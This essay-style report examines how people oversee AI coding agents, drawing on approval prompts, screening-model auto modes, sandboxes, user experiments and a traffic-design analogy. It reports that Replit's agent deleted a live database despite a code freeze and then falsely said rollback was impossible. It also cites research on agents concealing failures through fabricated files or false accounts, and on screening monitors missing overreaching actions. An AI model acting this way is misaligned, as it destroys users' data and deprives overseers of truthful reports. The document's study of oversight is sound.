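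Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that relying on agents also erodes the skills needed to oversee them. They build on Bainbridge's (1983) irony of automation, which is that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over. Much of their evidence comes from other uses of AI and automation. If they are right about coding agents, the problem would be worse for people who watch an agent work than for people who approve its actions, because watchers have to notice trouble without being prompted.

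The evidence that users become complacent about approval prompts is therefore stronger than the evidence that watching the agent is an effective replacement. The interruption figures show that experienced users stay involved, but not that they prevent harm. To test whether they do, a developer would have to compare the damage in similar tasks between users who approve each action and users who watch.

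### Screening instead of asking

Anthropic has since stopped relying on approval prompts by default. In August 2026, it switched new sessions on its individual and team plans to auto mode. By November 12, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

In Claude Code's auto mode, file reads and edits inside the project run without a check, since users can review those edits through version control. A second AI model screens most other actions, comparing each one with what the user asked for. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

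In an earlier evaluation, the screening blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work, but it missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8 to 30 percent. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action, though the experiment with paid testers suggests that few people do.

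Automatic screening can also make users complacent. If they feel safer and give the agent more to do, risk compensation may erase some of the benefit. In the experiment, auto mode let through 11 percent of dangerous commands, while testers let through 86 percent. An agent would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands in auto mode to cancel the gain, or about five times as many at the 17 percent miss rate. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode submitted about 25 percent more code changes, which is far below either increase, though a shift toward riskier tasks could matter more than the extra volume.

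Screening also makes the remaining prompts more meaningful. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the restricted area, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automatic reviewer denied seven of the 720. The agent found a safer alternative for four and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Users can read three prompts more easily than 720, and the reviewer has already found a problem with each. The snapshot doesn't show whether users read them more carefully.

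### Sandboxes and undo

A sandbox confines the agent to a restricted area, and the operating system enforces the boundary. In Claude Code, the sandbox typically lets commands change files in the project folder but not elsewhere, and it limits which internet addresses they can reach. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent. Other developers have made sandboxing the default, including Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent.

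The 84 percent figure measures interruptions, not harm. But a sandbox does protect users, even when they are tired, inexperienced or away from the desk. It also makes people less careful. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82 percent were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and some interviewees paid less attention there. Being less careful is sensible only for actions the sandbox contains. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* warns that a sandboxed agent can still alter a project it has permission to edit, or leak data if it has network access.

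Zhong and colleagues analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. The harm extended outside the project in 42 percent of the cases where they could tell how far it reached. A perfect sandbox around the project would not have prevented the other 58 percent. Some loss was permanent in 40 percent of the cases where they knew whether the user could recover. People are more likely to report disasters than minor mishaps, so these percentages don't represent ordinary use.

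Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, actions had run with automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not shown what the command would do (some reports involved both). In response, Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject it in the other three. Users still have to review the result, but only once, and they see which files changed instead of having to interpret a command.

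### Warning names

Claude Code has an option called "dangerously-skip-permissions" that turns off permission prompts. The name is an attempt to induce caution, since it changes how the user feels about the option but not what the agent can do. Other names are less forbidding. Codex calls its unrestricted setting "Full Access", and many developers call running an agent without approvals "YOLO mode", after "you only live once".

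Many people use Claude Code's mode for bypassing permissions despite the word "dangerously" in its name. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25 percent of interactive sessions started in this mode, and that 62 percent of users had either used it or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. The name may still have deterred others, but usage figures alone can't show how many. Turning off prompts can also be reasonable inside a well-isolated container. Anthropic could test the name's effect by randomly showing new users the option under either its current name or a neutral one. It would need to record how many people in each group chose the option, whether they used it in an isolated environment, and whether any difference lasted.

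Trębacz and colleagues argue that people frustrated by approval prompts switch to full access or write overly broad standing permissions. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing permission for at least some shell commands. A developer who adds prompts to make users more careful may therefore leave some of them less protected than before.

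### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze" and expected the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025).

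The code freeze was an instruction to the model, and nothing in the system enforced it. Lemkin later wrote that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in such tools, and that the agent had broken another freeze within seconds. Replit had also not yet separated the development database from the live one, so an agent working on the application could reach real data.

The freeze Lemkin trusted had protected nothing, but he did have one working protection, the ability to roll the project back to an earlier state. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out that, according to Replit's documentation, a rollback included database changes. But according to the agent's output, rollback was impossible and every version of the database was gone. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) records that Lemkin believed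 this at first, then found that the rollback worked.

The agent's output also attributed the deletion to panic. That output is poor evidence of the cause, because the same model had just given a false account of the rollback. Agents other than Replit's have also given false accounts. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent responded to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 percent and gave a false account in 11 percent. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's claim if he had known what he later learned.

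The account comes largely from Lemkin's own posts, which did not include the full sequence of prompts, and The Stack doubted that such a quickly built project should be called a production system. Still, Lemkin had been worried enough to order a freeze, so lack of caution was not the main problem. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. An enforced approval prompt might also have prevented the deletion if Lemkin had read it, but separate databases would have kept the agent away from the live data even if he had not been paying attention.

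## Experiments that give users of AI less reassurance

People who use coding agents choose their own settings, so usage figures can't show whether a less reassuring design makes anyone more careful. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to more and less reassuring versions of the same AI system. Some have delayed the AI's answer to give users time to think, made its tone less confident, or made its output harder to accept.

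Most of these experiments measure overreliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines it as relying on an AI system beyond its warranted capabilities, for example by accepting a wrong answer. Underreliance is the opposite mistake, such as rejecting a right answer. Both terms describe what people do, which may differ from how much they say they trust the system.

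### Why less reliance is not the goal

Suppose an AI system gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right. A decision is correct if the user accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. The numbers below are invented.

| What the user does | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 80 | 20 |
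| Rejects 30% of all advice, right or wrong | 14 | 24 | 62 |
| Rejects half of the wrong advice and 5% of the right | 10 | 4 | 86 |

The user who rejects everything never relies too much on the AI but makes the most mistakes. The user who is equally wary of all advice avoids six pieces of wrong advice and loses 24 pieces of right advice. This is worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice does more than four times as much harm as rejecting right advice. That could be true if the wrong advice is a command that deletes a database and an unnecessary refusal wastes a minute. But equal wariness becomes less worthwhile as the AI gets better. If 99 of every 100 actions are harmless, a user who is equally wary of all of them will refuse 99 harmless actions for each harmful one.

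An experiment that reports only how often people accepted wrong answers leaves out what they gave up by being more cautious, just as an accident count leaves out the people who have stopped using a street.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes users think for themselves before they see or accept an AI's output. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's first impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*, analyzing results from 199 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a lower-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to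 remove 75 percent of the time.

The experiment had six conditions. In one, participants had no AI. In two ordinary designs, they saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence as a percentage when the AI was uncertain. The other three used cognitive forcing. Participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own decision first, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

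When the AI was wrong, participants removed the ingredient it suggested 64 percent of the time with the ordinary designs and 48 percent with the forcing designs. The share who chose the right ingredient rose from 8 to 27 percent. But participants without any AI got 49 percent of the same questions right, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. On the complete task, which also required choosing the best replacement, overreliance fell only from 30 to 26 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

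Cognitive forcing made little difference to accuracy over all the questions. Participants chose the right ingredient 56 percent of the time with the ordinary designs and 57 percent with the forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues gave no separate figure for questions where the AI was right, but since it was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that participants got about 72 percent of the others right with the ordinary designs and 67 percent with the forcing designs. This loss is small and approximate, but it canceled most of the gain on questions where the AI was wrong, because the AI was right three times as often.

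Buçinca and colleagues described a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. They also rated them slightly lower on trust and preference, but those differences were not statistically significant. The stronger evidence for a trade-off is that trusting and liking a system more was correlated with doing worse when it was wrong. However, people who were already suspicious of the AI may have both rated it lower and checked it more, so an effective design may not have to be unpopular.

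The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. A 30-second wait may therefore work about as well as requiring people to decide first, although the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

### Making the answer sound less certain

The wording of an answer can greatly change whether people use it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 92 percent of answers that began "I'm completely sure it's", 68 percent of those that began with the fairly neutral "I would answer it's", and 4 percent of those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Every percentage in the table is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. The large differences show that wording can reduce reliance, but not that it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

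Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 people in the United States. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source, including the internet. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and the fourth saw no AI answers. The researchers adapted the AI answers from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were wrong. One group saw the answers without any expression of doubt. Another saw half of them with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and a third saw half with a general one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

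The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. The rest of the answer and its links stayed the same. This makes the experiment an unusually clean test of induced caution, because it removed reassurance but left protection in place, which hardly any street scheme has done.

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI 75 percent of the time and answered correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 81 and 64 percent for people who saw no hedges. General hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People without the AI answered correctly 74 percent of the time, about as often as the first-person group, so the hedges mostly kept a bad AI search engine from lowering people's accuracy.

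An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues separates the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong, which allows a comparison with cognitive forcing. If a change raises people's accuracy by G when the AI is wrong and lowers it by L when the AI is right, the two effects cancel when the AI's accuracy is G / (G + L). If the AI is more accurate than that, the change makes people less accurate overall.

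| Change | People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | People's accuracy when the AI was right | AI accuracy at which the effects cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing, meals | 8% → 27% | about 72% → 67% | about 79% |
| First-person hedge, medical questions | 44% → 52% | 92% → 89% | about 74% |
| General hedge, medical questions | 33% → 48% | 95% → 83% | about 57% |

The rows for hedges compare hedged and unhedged answers seen by the same group. All three cancellation points are rough and would change with the task and the people, but they show how much the results depend on the AI being unreliable. Kim and colleagues' search engine was right half the time, so caution helped. If the same hedges had been placed at random on answers from a system that was right 95 percent of the time, they would probably have made people less accurate.

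The table also complicates the finding that first-person hedges work better. General hedges had the larger effect on the answers they were attached to, both good and bad. The first-person group's advantage came partly from answers with no hedge at all. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people in that group got 44 percent of answers right, compared with 33 percent for people who never saw a hedge. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers may have made them warier of the rest. That general wariness would be closer to what Monderman wanted than a response to each separate cue. However, the estimates come from different statistical models and may not be strictly comparable.

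People in the first-person group were also less willing to use the system again. Their average rating was 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with general hedges. Their confidence in its answers fell from 3.95 to 3.66, but their beliefs about its ability and honesty did not change measurably. Most participants in the two hedged groups thought the system hedged because it could not answer the question well, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few suspected that its makers wanted to avoid liability or make it seem more human. A disclaimer on every answer would probably lead more people to suspect the liability motive, and it would not help them decide which answers to check.

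Hedging mainly on wrong answers would avoid most of the loss, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that it is still difficult to calculate reliably how uncertain a language model's answer is. Until developers can do so, those who add hedges are partly betting that users will check more and that the checking is worth their time.

### Making a plan harder to accept

An AI agent often shows the user a plan before or while it works. Accepting a bad plan can matter more than accepting one wrong answer, because every later step may depend on the plan. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions about a plan help people find its faults.

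In their experiment, 214 people in Britain and the United States reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article or analyzing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps. Participants first rated whether the output was ready to use. They then went through one of four procedures before rating it again and writing feedback:

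- clicking a button to proceed
- identifying an assumption behind at least one step of the plan
- choosing the most critical step and considering what would happen if it failed or changed
- answering both kinds of question

People who had to identify an assumption accepted faulty output least often, and people who had to imagine a step failing accepted it most often. This difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who simply clicked to proceed, so the comparison doesn't show that the assumptions question was better than no question. Asking both questions was no more effective than asking only about assumptions. The questions didn't measurably increase mental effort or significantly change how often people rejected sound output.

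A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, seems to contradict the first. In it, the assumptions question roughly halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no question. It also shows people doing better on the faulty plans than on the sound ones, although the raw figures show the reverse. The simplest explanation for both reversals is that the statistical model predicted inaccurate feedback and the paper described it as accurate. If so, the assumptions question more than doubled the odds of accurate feedback, a stronger result than Ghosh and colleagues reported. Otherwise, the question made accurate feedback less likely. Until somebody resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence in either direction.

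People also dropped out unevenly. The researchers assigned participants to the four procedures in rotation, but 60 people finished with the simple button and only 45 with the assumptions question. If the groups started at the same size, at least a quarter of the people assigned to that question left, and those who stayed may have been more patient. The question itself may not have made people leave, since 59 finished the procedure that included both questions.

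Participants found the what-if question more helpful, although it was associated with the worst results. As in the meal experiment, people's opinions of a design were a poor guide to whether it helped them.

Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) want much more friction than this. In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, they propose showing users deliberate disagreements between several AI systems, but their data come from counting research papers, not from a trial with users. Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that the content of an extra step matters more than the number of steps.

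### Checking work an agent has done

People who supervise agents often have to judge finished work, and a clearer display does not necessarily help them judge it more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the existing display, a long list of the agent's steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

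Saving time is a real benefit, but the extra confidence was unjustified, so the new display reassured people more without making their judgments any safer. Its content was similar to that of the assumptions question, but the interface presented the assumptions to users, while Ghosh and colleagues asked users to work them out. It is uncertain whether this difference explains the results, because the tasks and the people also differed.

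*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people supervising agents and found that they missed defects even when they actively checked the work. Participants ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Some misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely.

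This is a problem for any design that relies on induced caution. A worried user may run more tests, but if none of them can reveal the defect, the results will only reassure the user. Slowing down at a junction makes a driver safer even if they don't know what the danger is, but spending longer reading an agent's output may not make a user safer. The study recommends helping users recognize when their evidence can't support the conclusion they are about to draw.

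Visible failures made some participants check more carefully again, but the effect did not always last. The larger experiments were too short to show whether people stay careful after seeing the same hedge or question every day for a month. Participants spent about 15 minutes on the meal task, 20 minutes on the medical questions and an hour on the writing plans. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which is a reason to expect at least some of the caution to fade.

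### Who becomes more careful

Buçinca and colleagues checked whether cognitive forcing helped some people more than others. They divided participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 percent among people who scored high and from 3 to 6 percent among those who scored low. Only the first increase was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that forcing might widen the gap between the two groups.

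The evidence that the forcing designs affected people with a high and a low need for cognition differently is thin. For the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove, both groups improved significantly, by 21 and 17 percentage points. A significant result in only one group wouldn't show that the effect differed between them, which would require a direct comparison. The groups do seem to differ in how they felt about the designs. People with a high need for cognition trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while those with a low need for cognition rated the two about the same.

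Ibrahim and colleagues cite this experiment for the claim that people with a low need for cognition are more likely to overrely on AI, but its figures suggest the opposite. With the ordinary designs, people with a high need for cognition followed 77 percent of the wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove, compared with 50 percent for people with a low need. The low-need group still chose the right ingredient about as rarely, because its members made more mistakes of their own. Low overreliance can therefore result from confusion as well as from care.

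Other traits matter too, though the evidence is hard to interpret. In the writing experiment, people who scored higher on open-minded thinking and people more familiar with AI tools were less likely to change their rating of a plan after the questions. They may have been more stubborn or judged the plan better the first time.

These experiments provide little evidence about expertise or time pressure, because neither team compared experts with novices or gave some participants less time. Buçinca and colleagues chose nutrition because ordinary people could do the task, and Kim and colleagues chose medical questions that most people could not answer from memory. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people who are short of time or attention, including skilled professionals, tend to accept an AI's output without checking it. If they are right, the people who most need a pause may also click through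 it the fastest.

### Blind people who use AI agents

A pause helps only if users can find out what they need to know during it. Blind people often can't check an agent's work at a glance, and checking can be slow with a screen reader, which reads a page aloud piece by piece. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four blind or legally blind people a browser agent to use for a week on everyday tasks such as shopping and booking travel.

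The participants made 576 requests that the agent could in principle carry out. It marked 484 of them as completed, but had done only 189 of those correctly. In 113 cases it had failed. In the other 182, it had gone ahead although the user had left out a detail or preference, for example by choosing one of several equally cheap flavors of sparkling water. In 95 percent of these 182 cases, according to follow-up interviews, participants had not realized that there were other options. The word "completed" gave participants false reassurance. Like the blind pedestrians who walked in the roadway without knowing it, they had little reason to become more careful.

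Participants would also have done much worse without the agent. On a set of tasks that they tried both ways, they completed 40 percent with the agent, at about 42 seconds each, and 25 percent with only a screen reader, at about 217 seconds each. A blind user who relies too little on the agent therefore gets less done and takes longer, so a design that merely makes the agent seem less trustworthy could leave that person worse off. The study had no sighted participants, so it can't show how much more blind people lose from underreliance than sighted people do.

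Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that stops when the user's preference is unclear, describes the options and asks the user to choose. It also plays a sound for each action and can have a second AI model check the result. Ten blind or low-vision people tried nine tasks with Morae, OpenAI's Operator and the open-source agent TaxyAI.

| | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of nine | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
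| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Average time on a task | 129 seconds | 87 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Awareness of results (1–7) | 6.4 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Confidence in using the agent alone (1–7) | 6.6 | 5.5 | 2.2 |

If those times are averages over all nine tasks, participants spent about 212 seconds with Morae for each task they completed, compared with 200 with Operator and 193 with TaxyAI. Counting failed attempts, the pauses would then have added little time per completed task. All ten participants preferred Morae, whereas people in the meal and medical experiments tended to give the more cautious designs lower ratings. Participants probably preferred Morae because its pauses gave them information they lacked and a choice they wanted to make. But Morae differed from the other agents in several ways, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the pauses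 from that of the sounds and confirmations.

Pauses can also do harm when nobody needs them. In a separate test on 256 tasks, half of which called for a pause, Morae succeeded on 66 percent of the tasks that needed one and 45 percent of those that didn't. Operator succeeded on 51 and 56 percent. By these figures, Morae does better overall only if more than about 42 percent of tasks need a pause. In the field study, the agent should have asked in 182 of the 576 feasible requests, or 32 percent. With that mix, Operator would succeed slightly more often, at 54 percent compared with 51 percent. Part of Operator's lead on the simpler tasks that needed no pause may come from its special training rather than from fewer pauses.

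Counting successes also gives every failure equal weight. An unnecessary question wastes some of a blind user's time, but the user knows about it. If the agent buys the wrong thing and marks the task as completed, the user may not find out until the package arrives. One participant was happy to let the agent continue without asking, but thought other blind users might want more frequent pauses and suggested letting each person choose how often it stops.

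## Which parts of the street precedent apply to AI agents

Morae helped blind users by giving them information, whereas Monderman tried to make drivers careful by removing cues. A developer who copied him would remove cues that suggest an agent's work is safe, such as a check mark beside a finished task or a confident summary, and expect users to check the work themselves.

### The case for copying it

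The best support for the idea comes from Mitchell and colleagues' account of why people supervise agents badly, though they don't mention streets. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal, grant permissions, judge each step and foresee its consequences, while the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can review them. People cope by taking shortcuts. In studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite, users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced developers assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Monderman blamed road signs for a similar effect on drivers.

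People also make routine decisions quickly and automatically, and don't easily switch to deliberate thinking mid-task. A user who has just approved forty harmless commands is therefore badly prepared for a harmful one. The design has to break the habit, as a strange-looking junction might for drivers.

The problem could get worse over time. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users approve their work. A tired user may approve any plan that reads well, and if developers count that approval as a success, training will favor confident plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this loop is possible but don't demonstrate it. If it exists, the case for removing reassurance is stronger for agents than for streets, because users' trust would make agents more persuasive, whereas drivers' trust doesn't change road signs.

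Another advantage of software over streets is that a developer can remove reassurance without removing protection, for example by dropping the check mark but keeping the backup. Engineers can't do this with a curb, because the same structure provides both. The most defensible version of the proposal removes only reassurance, so it avoids the harm that street schemes did to blind pedestrians.

Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that the effects on people's thinking are modest and will shrink as users adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. They also cite self-reports of flagging attention and a brain-recording study of people writing essays with a language model, neither of which shows much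 about supervising agents. Approval prompts offer a better reply to the objection, because many people seem to have adapted to them by paying less attention.

Another objection is that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary. But people have to pay attention to benefit from an explanation, and an explanation can be wrong or make them trust the agent too much. This is a good argument against relying on explanations alone, but it doesn't apply to sandboxes or backups, which protect even users who read nothing.

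The last objection is that training will make agents so well behaved that nobody needs to watch them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that regulations already require oversight, and that agents flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail. Even if all of this is true, checking can become less worthwhile as errors become rarer. If an agent makes one harmful error in 10,000 actions, a user who checks each action for ten seconds spends nearly 28 hours checking for every error. That could make sense only if the harm would be severe or permanent.

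Even if their replies succeed, they support Monderman's aim more than his method. Mitchell and colleagues propose "strategic friction", which includes cognitive forcing. Most strategic friction adds a step, much as a speed bump adds an obstacle to a road. Monderman preferred to remove things and leave junctions bare, and he complained to McNichol in *Roads gone wild* that traffic engineers "always try to add something" when a road has a problem.

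### What writers on technology took from Monderman

Writers on technology have used the idea before, sometimes with more confidence than the Dutch record justifies. The Dezeen design column *Self-driving cars are the answer. But what is the question?* compares obeying traffic lights to outsourcing decisions to software, and says the data show junctions are safer without lights. Bollier, in *Fewer traffic signs better safety*, repeats a claim that casualties at a junction in Drachten fell from 36 in four years to two in the next two years. If this junction was the Laweiplein, the 36 probably include accidents in which nobody was hurt, because Gerlach and colleagues listed only eight injury accidents there in the four years before it was rebuilt.

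Shostack's *Hans Monderman and Risk* applies the idea to computer security and raises a problem that streets don't have. A road engineer decides what a village street looks like, but a criminal can build a website that feels just as safe. A reader commenting on the post added that Monderman's streets might work either because missing markings force drivers to pay attention or because a village setting triggers an existing habit of driving slowly. Most people have had little time to form careful habits around agents, so a developer could count only on the first effect, which is more likely to fade as the interface becomes familiar.

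None of these writers was discussing AI agents, so applying shared space to agents is an inference. It depends on how closely supervising an agent resembles using a shared street.

### Five conditions for caution to work

Extra caution is most likely to reduce harm when the five conditions below hold.

| Condition | Slow shared street | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| The person can see the hazard in time | Usually, if sighted | Often not |
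| The person can slow the process | Yes, and slowing makes a collision less severe | Before an action, but often not during it |
| Feedback comes quickly | A near miss is obvious at once | An error may stay hidden for weeks |
| The cautious person is the one who would be harmed | True of pedestrians, much less of drivers | Often, but other people may be harmed too |
| Both sides can negotiate | Yes, if each can perceive the other | The agent can ask questions but has nothing to lose |

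A driver who looks up at a slow junction will usually see the pedestrian, but a user who looks harder at an agent's work may still not see that it called a real tool with the wrong settings or misreported what the tool returned. Mitchell and colleagues note that even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan, can be unanswerable in practice. Worrying more doesn't help someone who can't detect the hazard, so in this respect a sighted user can be closer to the blind pedestrians in Muntendam than to Monderman's drivers.

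A user at an approval prompt has more control than any driver, since the agent waits as long as the user likes. But slower driving protects people partly by making collisions less severe, whereas an agent that takes a minute longer to delete a database does the same damage.

Drivers who misjudge a junction find out at once, when they hear a horn or have to brake hard, but someone who approves an agent's bad change may never connect it with a fault that appears a month later. Every careless approval that turns out well also strengthens the habit. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. If the system then showed users what they had missed, harmless planted errors would work like near misses on the road. Users might also stay cautious, because they would keep encountering new errors. The drawback is that employers could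 use the results to monitor employees and judge their performance.

Users often risk their own files, so they have more reason to be careful than drivers do. But an agent can also publish a customer's data or make a payment from somebody else's account. A user in a hurry then gains by approving while another person bears the risk, much as drivers at Elwick Square saved time when pedestrians held back. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person overseeing the agent not benefit when its work is approved. Stephen, in *When individual experience isn’t enough*, draws a related lesson from Monderman that designers should consider how a product affects a community as well as how it feels to each user. Stephen accepts the safety claims for shared space without questioning them, but the lesson doesn't depend on them.

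The comparison is weakest for negotiation. *A discrete choice model for solving conflict situations between pedestrians and vehicles* (2017) describes people in shared spaces taking priority or giving way, and adjusting their path and speed in response to each other. Uncertainty can make both people careful, so either can prevent a collision. If two people on course to collide each fail to react half the time, independently of each other, they will collide a quarter of the time. If only one of them can react, they will collide half the time. Removing a check mark from the screen may make the user more careful, but it doesn't affect the agent.

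A road engineer has to influence drivers through what they see, because the engineer doesn't control their cars. An agent's developer can directly restrain the source of the danger, by limiting what the agent can reach or having another model screen its actions, and so has much less need to make the user uneasy.

### Caution with and without undo

Wikipedia is the most useful software comparison to Drachten. Zittrain (2006), in *The Future of the Internet*, pointed out that the encyclopedia began with few rules and no gatekeepers, and anyone's edit appeared immediately. But the software kept every version of a page, so anyone who noticed a mistake or vandalism could restore the earlier text with a few clicks. Wikipedia could do without checks in advance partly because mistakes were easy to undo, unlike a collision. It also added rules as it grew, much as all three Dutch schemes ended up with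 zebra crossings. Editors may not reverse other people's changes to an article more than three times a day, and administrators can lock pages that attract vandals.

An invented example shows how much undo matters for an agent. Suppose the agent makes 10 harmful errors and undo, where available, repairs half of those the user misses. A reassured user catches two errors and a wary user catches six. In the last column, the wary user has become less vigilant and also catches only two.

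| User and design | Caught | Repaired by undo | Harmful errors left | Left after vigilance fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassured, with undo | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Wary, without undo | 6 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Wary, with undo | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

At first, making the user wary works as well as providing undo. But a user without undo has to keep catching 60 percent of the errors indefinitely to do as well as a reassured user who has it. The number of errors left is:

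errors left = errors × (1 − share caught) × (1 − share repaired)

The effects of caution and undo multiply, so a developer has no reason to give up one to get the other. Undo could make people careless, as risk compensation predicts, but even a user who stopped checking altogether would have five harmful errors, compared with eight for a user without undo whose vigilance had faded. That advantage would disappear only if the careless user also let the agent make 60 percent more errors, for example by giving it riskier work.

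The example assumes that undo repairs half of the missed errors, whatever the agent is doing. But a backup can restore a deleted file and can't take back a leaked password, and some of the losses in the reports Zhong and colleagues collected were permanent. When an action can't be reversed, undo repairs nothing, and a wary user is better off, with four errors left instead of eight. Induced caution is therefore most useful for irreversible actions.

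### Honesty and paternalism

The headline of McNichol's article suggested that making driving "seem more dangerous" could make it safer. A developer could make an agent seem more dangerous by leaving out an unjustified sign of safety, hiding a justified one, or inventing a danger. Only the first gives the user a more accurate picture.

If an agent marks tasks as completed without checking the results, removing the mark deceives nobody. But hiding a backup to make users worry about their files is deceptive, and it could leave them thinking that lost data can't be recovered, as Lemkin briefly did. False warnings are deceptive too, and people who see through them have a reason to ignore real ones. The false message about processing an image and the randomly placed hedges used in the experiments would also be dishonest in a product.

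Some signs are true but easy to overinterpret. Another reader of Shostack's post gave the example of the padlock in a web browser. It shows that users can know whom they are dealing with, but many take it to mean that they are safe. Removing the padlock would hide true information, so a better remedy is to state exactly what a sign covers, for example that the user can restore deleted files until midnight but can't recall emails.

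It also matters where the sign comes from. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they couldn't reach. A message that a backup exists should therefore come from a program that has checked for one, not just from the model's own summary.

In *The Design of Future Things*, Norman (2007) proposed nearly the opposite of withholding cues. In a lecture about automation in cars, he recommended natural signals that keep people continually aware of what a machine is doing without annoying them. Norman was proposing this approach rather than testing it, but it avoids the honesty problem. A user who can hear that an agent is deleting files has a real reason to pay attention, so the designer doesn't need to create doubt.

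Even honest friction can be paternalistic. People who run an agent without approval prompts may understand the risk, and a developer who makes them answer questions first overrides their judgment for their own good. Defenders can reply that the aim is calibrated trust, which means trusting an agent as much as its reliability warrants. On this view, removing a false cue gives people better information to choose with, so it doesn't override their choice.

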